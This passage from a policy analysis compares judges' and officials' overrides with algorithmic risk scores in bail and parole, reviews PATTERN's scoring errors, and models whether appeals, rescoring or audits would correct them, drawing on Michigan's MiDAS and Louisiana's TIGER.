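The researchers also estimated the results if the PSA had made every decision. No group in the trial was decided by the PSA alone, so they could calculate only a range for each estimate. Even so, the PSA would have produced clearly more false positives than the official did, with no clear reduction in false negatives. The researchers found a similar result when they gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the same facts as the PSA and asked it to choose between cash bail and release.

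They stressed that these results illustrated a new statistical method and used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. The results for the full trial were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the official could see the PSA, compared with 58% when the official couldn't. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new offense before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. There was no significant difference in missed court dates, violent crime or days in jail either.

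Danser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The PSA may have distinguished risk poorly in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. Cash bail may also have had little effect, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect forecast would have changed few outcomes.

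### Why the two studies disagree

One study found that most judges did worse than a tool, and the other found that a tool would have done worse than court officials. Looking at the two comparisons together makes these results easier to reconcile.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do judges who see a score choose better than the tool would? | Does seeing a score improve decisions? |
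| Decision | Release or jail | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Number released by human and tool | Equal, by design | Tool stricter than the official |
| Outcomes | Missed court and new arrests, mainly combined | Missed court, new crime and violent crime, each separately |
| Source of evidence | Near-random assignment of judges | Random choice of hearings |

Showing officials a good score may not help much, even in a court where following it could lead to better decisions, because the officials may misuse or ignore it.

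The findings conflict more sharply over how a tool would perform alone, and much of the conflict comes from how strict each tool was allowed to be. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the official required it for about 25%. About 5% of defendants committed a new violent crime. Suppose that exactly five of every 100 defendants would do so if released on a signature bond. Even if the PSA recommended cash bail for all five, its 36 recommendations would include 31 false positives. The official could make at most 25, even if none of the five were required to post cash bail. The PSA would therefore produce more false positives for violent crime however well it ranked defendants by risk.

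Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by making the tool release as many people as each judge did, so their method tests whether the judge or the tool is better at ranking defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison tests the recommendation as the county set it, including its cut-points. A county needs that result when deciding whether to follow its current tool automatically, but the result doesn't show that the official would beat a more lenient version of the same tool.

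The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how bad a false positive would have to be, relative to a false negative, for the official to be clearly preferable to the PSA. For missed court dates, unnecessary cash bail had to be at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed appearance. For violent crime, it had to be at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. Below those ratios, the data did not show which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio they tested. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judge and the tool jailed equal numbers of people, so comparing them did not require weighing the harm of jailing someone.

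The tools probably also differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool using data on local defendants and updated it several times, and the tool predicted almost as well as a more complex machine-learning model. The PSA uses the same scoring formula everywhere. A court official has more room to improve on a tool that predicts poorly, so neither study can establish how a reviewer would compare with PATTERN.

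A second PSA trial, in four Utah counties, shows that the direction of overrides depends on local practice. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that Utah judges were usually harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of all cases, judges who had not seen the PSA required cash bail when the tool would have recommended release without it. That share fell to 46.1% when judges saw the PSA. In Dane County, by contrast, judges were usually more lenient when they overrode the tool.

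The Utah judges decided from paper files, with no hearing. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal record they chose to look up. Here is how many defendants had a new arrest or citation for a jailable offense within two years, among cases in which the judge did not see the PSA:

| | Tool recommended release | Tool did not recommend release |
|---|---|---|
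| Judge required no cash bail | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| Judge required cash bail | 14.0% | 23.1% |

In both columns, people the judge released without cash bail were less likely to have a new arrest or citation. The judges may have noticed something the recommendation missed, but that could simply be which defendants had longer records, since a yes-or-no recommendation discards much of the detail in the underlying scores. Cash bail can also affect the outcome, for instance by keeping someone in jail for part of the two years. Imai and colleagues warn that raw figures like these can't show whether the judges decided correctly.

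### Race and the direction of overrides

Departures from a score can reduce or increase racial disparities. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave if released. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the tool would have produced. These judges also tended to forecast better, so the city's judges did not generally have to choose between accuracy and racial fairness.

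The evidence from Virginia is less encouraging. In 2003 the state introduced a tool to help judges identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize a 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that judges' departures from the tool's advice were related to defendants' age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may explain the racial difference, although the judges could also have been responding to facts missing from the data.

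A prisoner might cite marriage or employment in a petition to a review board. Both may well be relevant, but some prisoners are much more likely than others to have a spouse or a job waiting for them. A board that gave these facts a lot of weight could apply the same standard to every petition and still mostly help people who were already better off.

In Dane County, Danser and colleagues found that showing the PSA did not significantly change their measures of racial fairness. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found no substantial effect on racial differences. It did find tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that decisions based on the PSA alone would have produced especially many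 false positives among non-white defendants.

PATTERN's general scale overstates Black men's risk relative to white men's. A prison board that is good at spotting such errors should therefore approve petitions from Black men somewhat more often than petitions from white men with the same scores, if the two groups apply with equally good evidence. If the board's log showed the opposite, that would be a reason to look closely at its decisions.

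Staff who recommend overrides may also lean toward the stricter outcome. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial services officers could recommend a departure from the tool if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The officers would probably face criticism if a person they had recommended for release committed a crime. A prison case manager's job is more like theirs than like a judge's, so if prison staff could depart from PATTERN in either direction, they might raise more risk categories than they lowered.

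### The wider record

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They describe the results of comparisons between human and computer forecasts as mixed. Their review draws on targeted searches and studies they already knew, and they don't claim it is exhaustive.

The strongest result in favor of algorithms comes from a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. In simulations, their machine-learning model could reduce crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people charged with something minor and to be too strict with low-risk people facing a serious charge. A model trained only to copy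 the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it applied their general habits more consistently.

Ashesh Rambachan later studied the same data with fewer assumptions about what the judges wanted, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. This figure is a minimum and covers only one type of mistake, so it doesn't contradict the 90% figure from the mid-Atlantic city. Rambachan found that an algorithm would improve outcomes if it took over only the decisions where judges made such mistakes. The benefits of letting it take over every decision were less clear, and depended on how one weighed jail against crime.

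Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis that combined 22 studies of what happens after a court adopts a risk assessment tool. It found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Many compared a court before and after it adopted a tool, when other things may also have changed. A 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that tools made racial disparities worse, but also reported a lack of good studies.

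Evidence from other occupations is mixed too. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who more often overrode a test hired worse employees. In another study, most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't apply. Expertise may help, but outsiders can't easily tell whether someone is using it.

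### How an appeal differs from an override

These studies all tested people who make front-line decisions, mostly quickly and in every case that comes before them. None tested a panel that hears appeals. A review board would see only the cases that prisoners brought to it, and would have more time and new documents. These differences could make its departures from the score more accurate.

Letting prisoners choose whether to apply could help if those with strong evidence were the most likely to do so. Meehl's broken-leg example concerned a rare and decisive fact, and a board might see more such facts in a year than a bail judge who hears every case. However, a prisoner at medium risk with no new evidence has little to lose by applying, so the board would still have to pick out the good petitions.

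More information would not necessarily help either. In the mid-Atlantic city, the stronger and weaker judges had much the same reports, and the extra facts made the weaker judges less accurate. A board that read a full medical file might learn that a man could no longer walk. It might also read a disturbing account of his crime, which could influence its members even though PATTERN had already counted everything in it that predicted reoffending.

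A board that considered only requests for a lower category would also have a narrower job than a bail judge. The 90% figure combines departures in both directions, including decisions to jail people whom the tool would have released. It doesn't measure how often lenient exceptions alone were mistaken, so a board can't use it as its own expected failure rate.

The method used in the mid-Atlantic city suggests how to judge such a board fairly. Suppose it approved 100 petitions from men at medium risk on the general scale, and 45 of those men had a new arrest or returned to custody within three years. That would be well below the 59% rate for medium-risk men as a whole. But the Bureau could also have let another 100 men use their credits by raising the cut-point slightly, without holding any hearings. If 45 of those men had also failed, the board would have been no better at choosing than the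 formula. If 55 had failed, its members would have added something useful. (The 45 and 55 are invented for the example.)

Missing outcomes would be less of a problem in prison than in bail, because most prisoners whose petitions fail will eventually be released, and researchers could then see how many are arrested again. But those prisoners would be older and might have completed more programs, so their behavior would not show exactly what they would have done if released earlier. If the Bureau assigned petitions to several panels at random, some panels would probably approve more than others. Researchers could use those differences to estimate what the refused prisoners would have done, as they did with the bail judges.

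## Can individual appeals repair errors that affect everyone?

A review board sees only the files that prisoners bring to it, but PATTERN's worst known faults affected thousands of people at once. Official reviews record who found those faults and how long the Bureau took to correct them. They also help readers judge whether a reviewer looking at one file could have found the same faults.

### Who found PATTERN's faults

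In August 2020, seven months after the Bureau began scoring people, the National Institute of Justice hired Hester and Labrecque to carry out PATTERN's first yearly test. The two consultants, who later ran the 2024 revalidation, began with the developers' data and computer code. They found so many discrepancies that the institute postponed the test until the tool had been corrected, according to its *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021).

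The simplest faults were misprints in tables that the Justice Department had published. Two of them hurt prisoners. On the men's violent scale, the item for time since the last serious incident report could add up to six points instead of three, and on the women's violent scale, criminal history could add up to 20 points instead of 10. The other two favored prisoners. On the women's general scale, the item for time since the last serious incident report could add only three points instead of six, and the men's general scale put scores of 9 and 10 in the minimum category instead of the low one.

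The deeper faults were in the data the developers had used to calculate the points. They had measured age and eleven other facts as of the day of release, but the Bureau has to score people while they are still in prison. They had counted each day in a prison factory job as a separate completed program. People who had finished both residential and nonresidential drug treatment got credit only for the nonresidential kind, which earns fewer points off. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reports that the share of people who had completed drug treatment was 21% in the original data and 7% in the corrected data. The share fell largely because treatment tends to come just before release, after the last assessment.

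When the consultants recalculated the weights, 37 of the 60 possible ones changed. They and the Bureau's research office then separately scored all 130,669 people in the study population, who were in custody on 28 November 2020, under both the old version and a provisional new one. Their results matched. The old version had put 14,170 people in a different category from the new one, and adding up the published figures shows the direction of the errors:

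| | Category too high | Category too low |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,730 | 6,680 |
| Women | 322 | 438 |
| Total | 7,052 | 7,118 |
| Of these, on the wrong side of the line for using credits | 2,893 | 2,585 |

The two totals are close partly because the consultants tried to set new cut-points that kept about the same share of people in each category, so when some people moved down, others had to move up. "Too high" and "too low" mean only that the old category differed from the provisional one. The version the Bureau eventually adopted used different cut-points on the general scales, so 14,170 is a good estimate of how much the faulty data mattered, but the correct category for some of those people may still be disputed.

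The Bureau's research office found another problem in how staff filled in the scoring sheets. It compared the categories staff had recorded by hand with those from a simulator, a program that computed scores from the Bureau's database, and more than 20% did not match. If that share applies to the whole study population, the mismatches involve over 26,000 people. Hamilton treats them all as staff mistakes, but some may have been the simulator's, since programmers later changed a few of its data sources.

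### How long correction took

The institute published its first review on 20 January 2021 and promised that the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people. A revised edition reduced this to the 1,745 people whose category the misprints had changed, with a deadline of 28 February. A footnote explained that the Attorney General had not approved the new weights. By the end of the year, the Bureau had corrected its scoring sheets and reassessed the 1,745.

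In January 2022 Hamilton told the House subcommittee that the Bureau had no plans to correct the others' categories until the Attorney General approved a new version. NPR's Carrie Johnson reported the same month that they still needed to be re-evaluated. The Attorney General approved version 1.3 that April, about a year and a half after the consultants found the faults.

The Bureau dealt with the mistakes in manual scoring more quickly. It automated the calculation in August 2021 and said everyone would get an automated score at their next regular review. Hamilton still thought it unclear whether anyone would remedy the earlier misclassifications. There seems to be no published count of old assessments the Bureau replaced or credits it restored.

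The institute argued that the wrong categories had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had kept people out of programs anyway. But it acknowledged that the Bureau also used the scores to help decide who was suitable for home confinement. In the November 2020 figures, 767 people rated low risk would have been rated minimum risk under the provisional version. Some of them may have lost their priority for home confinement as a result.

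The department was slow with the new weights because it wanted the Independent Review Committee and others to examine them first. The original developers had worked in a hurry, since Congress allowed only 210 days from the passage of the Act, and a government shutdown used up some of that time. A rushed revision might have introduced new mistakes. The misprints needed no such review, and the Bureau corrected them within months.

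### What one file would have revealed

Suppose a 45-year-old woman had asked for a review in 2020. She is invented, but the points and cut-points come from version 1.2.

| Fact in the record | General scale | Violent scale, as printed | Violent scale, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 45 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Eleven criminal history points | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Serious violence within five years | 7 | 7 | 7 |
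| Current offense violent | Not counted | 3 | 3 |
| High school diploma | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| No need for drug treatment | −12 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | 31 | 23 | 15 |
| Category | Low | Medium | Low |

The misprint alone kept her from using her credits. A reviewer who filled in a new sheet would have got 23 again. A reviewer might have wondered why criminal history could add four times as many points as age on this scale, but less than twice as many on the women's general scale. But the reviewer would have needed the developers' computer files to prove that this was a misprint.

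The wrong weights were even harder to see. Staff counted completed programs according to the published definition, so a prisoner's file would have contained the right number of programs and the right points for that number. But the developers had worked out the points from a count of something else. Only a person with the code and the records of thousands of released prisoners could have found the error. Someone might have done so if the department had put the tool through an outside test before using it, as Green proposes.

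A disagreement about how to count incident reports falls between these cases. The Bureau counted reports from pretrial detention or transit, which the developers had left out. A reviewer could have seen the date of such a report in a single file and asked whether it should count. But the published definition did not settle the question, and the answer would have applied to everyone with a similar report.

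Individual review was best suited to mistakes in manual scoring, which were also the most common. A reviewer with the guide and the prisoner's record could have redone the score sheet and found the wrong number. But prisoners would have had trouble knowing when to ask for a review. Staff entered only the final category in the database and left the item scores on paper, so the research office had to get a sample of paper files from the regional offices to find out what had gone wrong. It found that staff made more mistakes on complicated items, such as incident reports and programs, than on simple ones, such as whether someone had a sex offense conviction.

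Automation should have left few such mistakes for a board to find. However, the simulator used the same database as the automated scores, so comparing the two could not reveal a wrong date or a missing certificate in that database. PATTERN's error record therefore provides little evidence of how common input errors are, the errors that an appeal is best placed to correct.

### The arithmetic of appeals

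Appeals may correct few errors even when reviewers can recognize them. The numbers in the following example are invented, though the overall error rate of 11% is close to the one the consultants found.

Of 10,000 prisoners, 1,100 are in the wrong category, 700 of them too high and 400 too low. Ten per cent of the 700 appeal, and reviewers correct 60% of those cases, or 42. Another 4,000 prisoners are correctly placed in the categories that bar them from using credits. Five per cent of them also appeal, and reviewers wrongly lower the category in 10% of those cases, or 20. The number of prisoners in the wrong category falls from 1,100 to 1,078.

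The same calculation can be written as a formula. If *a* is the share of the 700 who appeal, *c* the share of their appeals that reviewers get right, *b* the share of the 4,000 who appeal and *d* the share of those whom reviewers wrongly lower, then:

wrong categories left = 1,100 − 700*ac* + 4,000*bd*

Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Assumption | Cases reviewed | Corrected | New errors | Wrong categories left |
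|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 270 | 42 | 20 | 1,078 |
| Three times as many people appeal | 810 | 126 | 60 | 1,034 |
| Better reviewers (*c* = 90%, *d* = 2%) | 270 | 63 | 4 | 1,041 |
| More appeals and better reviewers | 810 | 189 | 12 | 923 |
| Worse reviewers (*c* = 40%, *d* = 20%) | 270 | 28 | 40 | 1,112 |
| All 4,700 appeal, better reviewers | 4,700 | 630 | 80 | 550 |

Worse reviewers leave more people in the wrong category than there were at the start, because most people who appeal are already in the right one. Even if everyone in a barred category appealed to the better reviewers, there would still be half as many errors as at the start. Most of these would be the 400 people whose category is too low, who have no reason to appeal.

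If officials instead corrected the tool once and rescored everyone, and this fixed 90% of the errors, only 110 people would still be in the wrong category, and no hearings would be needed. Even if the correction also misplaced 1% of the 8,900 people who had been in the right category, it would add only 89 errors, for a total of 199, which is still far fewer than any of the appeal schemes would leave.

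The example also overstates how well appeals work, for two reasons. PATTERN's errors were evenly split between too high and too low, so a smaller share of them would have produced complaints than in the example. Reviewers can also correct 60% of the justified appeals only if they can see the error in the file. If the error came from the tool's weights and reviewers could not see it, they would correct nobody and still wrongly lower 20 people, leaving 1,120 in the wrong category.

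If the errors were scattered through the prisoners' records, appeals would be better than rescoring everyone, which would reproduce a clerk's wrong date. Finding such errors means searching the original documents, which takes far more work than running a program, but the Bureau could at least start with the records prisoners complained about.

Rescoring everyone also harms people who had benefited from a mistake. It raises their category, and 2,585 people in the November 2020 population would have lost the normal right to use their credits. The Bureau could instead lower the categories that were too high and leave the others alone until the next regular assessment. In the example, that would leave 400 wrong categories, but nobody would lose a benefit because of the government's mistake.

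The review could let each of the 42 people spend months at home rather than in prison. They would have a good claim to a review even if their corrections barely changed the total number of errors.

### What happened in Michigan

The 10% appeal rate in the example may be a little high. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), 4,955 of the fraud findings from this period were resolved through appeals, and another 62,784 were never appealed. By these figures, about 7% went through an appeal.

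Many people may not have known that they could appeal, or why they should. In April 2016, a state audit found that the unemployment agency needed to explain its accusations more clearly, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Prisoners who are told only their risk category have a similar problem, though they do know that the category exists.

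The agency eventually reviewed all the cases in which nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. In the other 22,589 cases, the computer had flagged possible fraud and referred the case to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. Altogether it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and had to refund $20.8 million (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017).

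The lower rate for investigated cases may mean that investigators caught some of the computer's mistakes, or that the computer sent them stronger cases. Either way, almost half of the findings in those cases were reversed on review, even though a person had been involved in each one.

Many of the mistakes had the same cause. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases that involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight. Averaging her pay over all thirteen weeks gives $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed benefits. The US Department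 of Labor later told the agency to stop using this method.

A reviewer with one file could have found this error by asking the employer for weekly figures, so it was easier to detect than PATTERN's wrong weights. But correcting it for one woman did not help the thousands of others whose wages the agency had averaged. Only 0.5% of the reversals came from cases that the state's hearing system had sent back to the agency.

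A reversed finding did not always mean that the person had done nothing wrong. In its final review, the agency said that most of the people concerned had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The agency was defending its record, but it had also been reversing the wage cases by default unless an employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often failed to cooperate, so some of those people might have lost if all the facts had been available.

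Some of the people affected also sued. In January 2024 a state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The Michigan Supreme Court had already limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Of the 8,205 people eligible, 3,206 (about two in five) filed a claim for compensation, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*.

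### When the score is right: Louisiana

In Louisiana, a risk score can bar a prisoner from parole even when it is calculated correctly. Since August 2024, state law has allowed parole hearings only for prisoners rated low risk by a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). ProPublica, a news organization that investigated the law with Verite News, reported that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Experts told the reporters that no other state used risk scores to exclude people from parole automatically.

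Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when the state canceled his hearing. He had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offenses, and he had learned a trade and taken anger management classes. TIGER rated him a moderate risk. It counts factors such as work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, but nothing a person does in prison. Alexander admits that he once broke his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, so a review board that checked this fact would find it correct.

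Before the law changed, the parole board could see a prisoner's TIGER score and disagree with it. In 2021 Alonzo Allen came before the board with the same score as Alexander and a similar criminal history. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and Allen said it was. His warden praised Allen's efforts to overcome his addiction, and the board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica spoke to him nearly four years later, he was driving trucks and had not violated his parole. His case shows what a hearing could add, but one success can't show how often the board was right to disregard a score.

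The law's sponsor, State Senator Patrick McMath, said it would stop hopeless petitions from delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. The reporters found that the board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. One of TIGER's creators said the tool was meant to help prisons decide what classes or counseling a person needed. That makes its use for parole questionable, but it doesn't make Alexander's score an error that a records review could correct.

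According to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026), Louisiana's parole board released 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the previous two. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. TIGER is only part of the reason for the decline. The state also began to require a unanimous vote and three years without a disciplinary offense, up from one. The parole board's director also said that earlier reforms had already released many of the easier cases.

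Legal scholars told ProPublica that the law might violate the constitutional ban on making a punishment harsher after the crime. No reported court decision seems to have addressed that argument, and the rule does not seem to have been amended. In May 2026, ProPublica's *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* still described the algorithm as one reason for the low number of releases. A board could help a prisoner whose record wrongly listed a parole violation, but it could help Alexander only if it had the power to hold the hearing that the law has taken away.

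### Appeals as warnings

Supporters of a review board can reply that appeals are useful even if few people file them, because a handful of complaints may reveal a fault that officials can then correct for everyone.

In Michigan, appeals against findings of unemployment fraud gave good reason to check the cases that nobody had appealed. A review by the state auditor in February 2016 found that only 8% of the appeals had upheld the finding of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). For comparison, judges changed 41% of all the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. People who appeal tend to have better cases than people who don't, so the appeals exaggerated the problem. But the agency later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed and reversed 70% of them.

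According to Government Technology, records show that officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they stopped letting the system make findings on its own. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* reported that when a member of Congress demanded that the state reopen the cases that nobody had appealed, a spokesman replied that state law barred the agency from re-examining cases more than a year old. The agency later did review them.

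A prison board could use appeals to detect shared faults only if someone checked its log for recurring items. In the invented example, reviewers corrected 42 categories. If 30 of the corrections concerned the same item, the board should suspect a shared fault. If the corrections were spread across many items and prisons, clerks had probably made separate mistakes.

The log should include rejected complaints. Reviewers would have rejected an appeal from the 45-year-old woman because her score matched the printed sheet. But if several women with long criminal records had complained about the violent scale, and all had the same unexpected number of points, the board could have asked the consultants to look at that item. Legislators in Louisiana might also learn from rejected complaints how many people as old and ill as Alexander the rule excludes.

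Appeals would still reveal only errors that hurt the people who file them. The 7,118 people whose categories were too low would not have appeared in the log. The board, or an auditor working with it, would need to check a random sample of files from people who had not appealed. It would also need to be able to run the scoring software on the whole prison population, as the Bureau's research office did in 2020. Once an appeal had shown that the software misread a particular entry, a search could find within a day everyone else with that entry.

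A pattern of errors can persist after it is found if nobody has to act on it. In January 2021 the Justice Department had a list of the people whose risk category would change under new weights, but those people waited more than a year because only the Attorney General could approve the weights. A board could shorten such delays if it had the power to order rescoring and replace old assessments.

That power should probably depend on the kind of fault. If the sheet contains a misprint, the right number is already known, so the board could order the Bureau to rescore everyone affected at once. New weights require choices about data and cut-points that a panel of reviewers is poorly qualified to make, so the board could instead require the department to publish a decision by a fixed date. Until then, the Bureau could let people use their credits if either version rated them low risk, though some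 of them would turn out to be medium risk.

A board with all these powers would do much of an auditor's work, and Congress could give the same powers to an auditor who heard no appeals. The auditor would still depend on prisoners to point out what the database lacks, such as a certificate.
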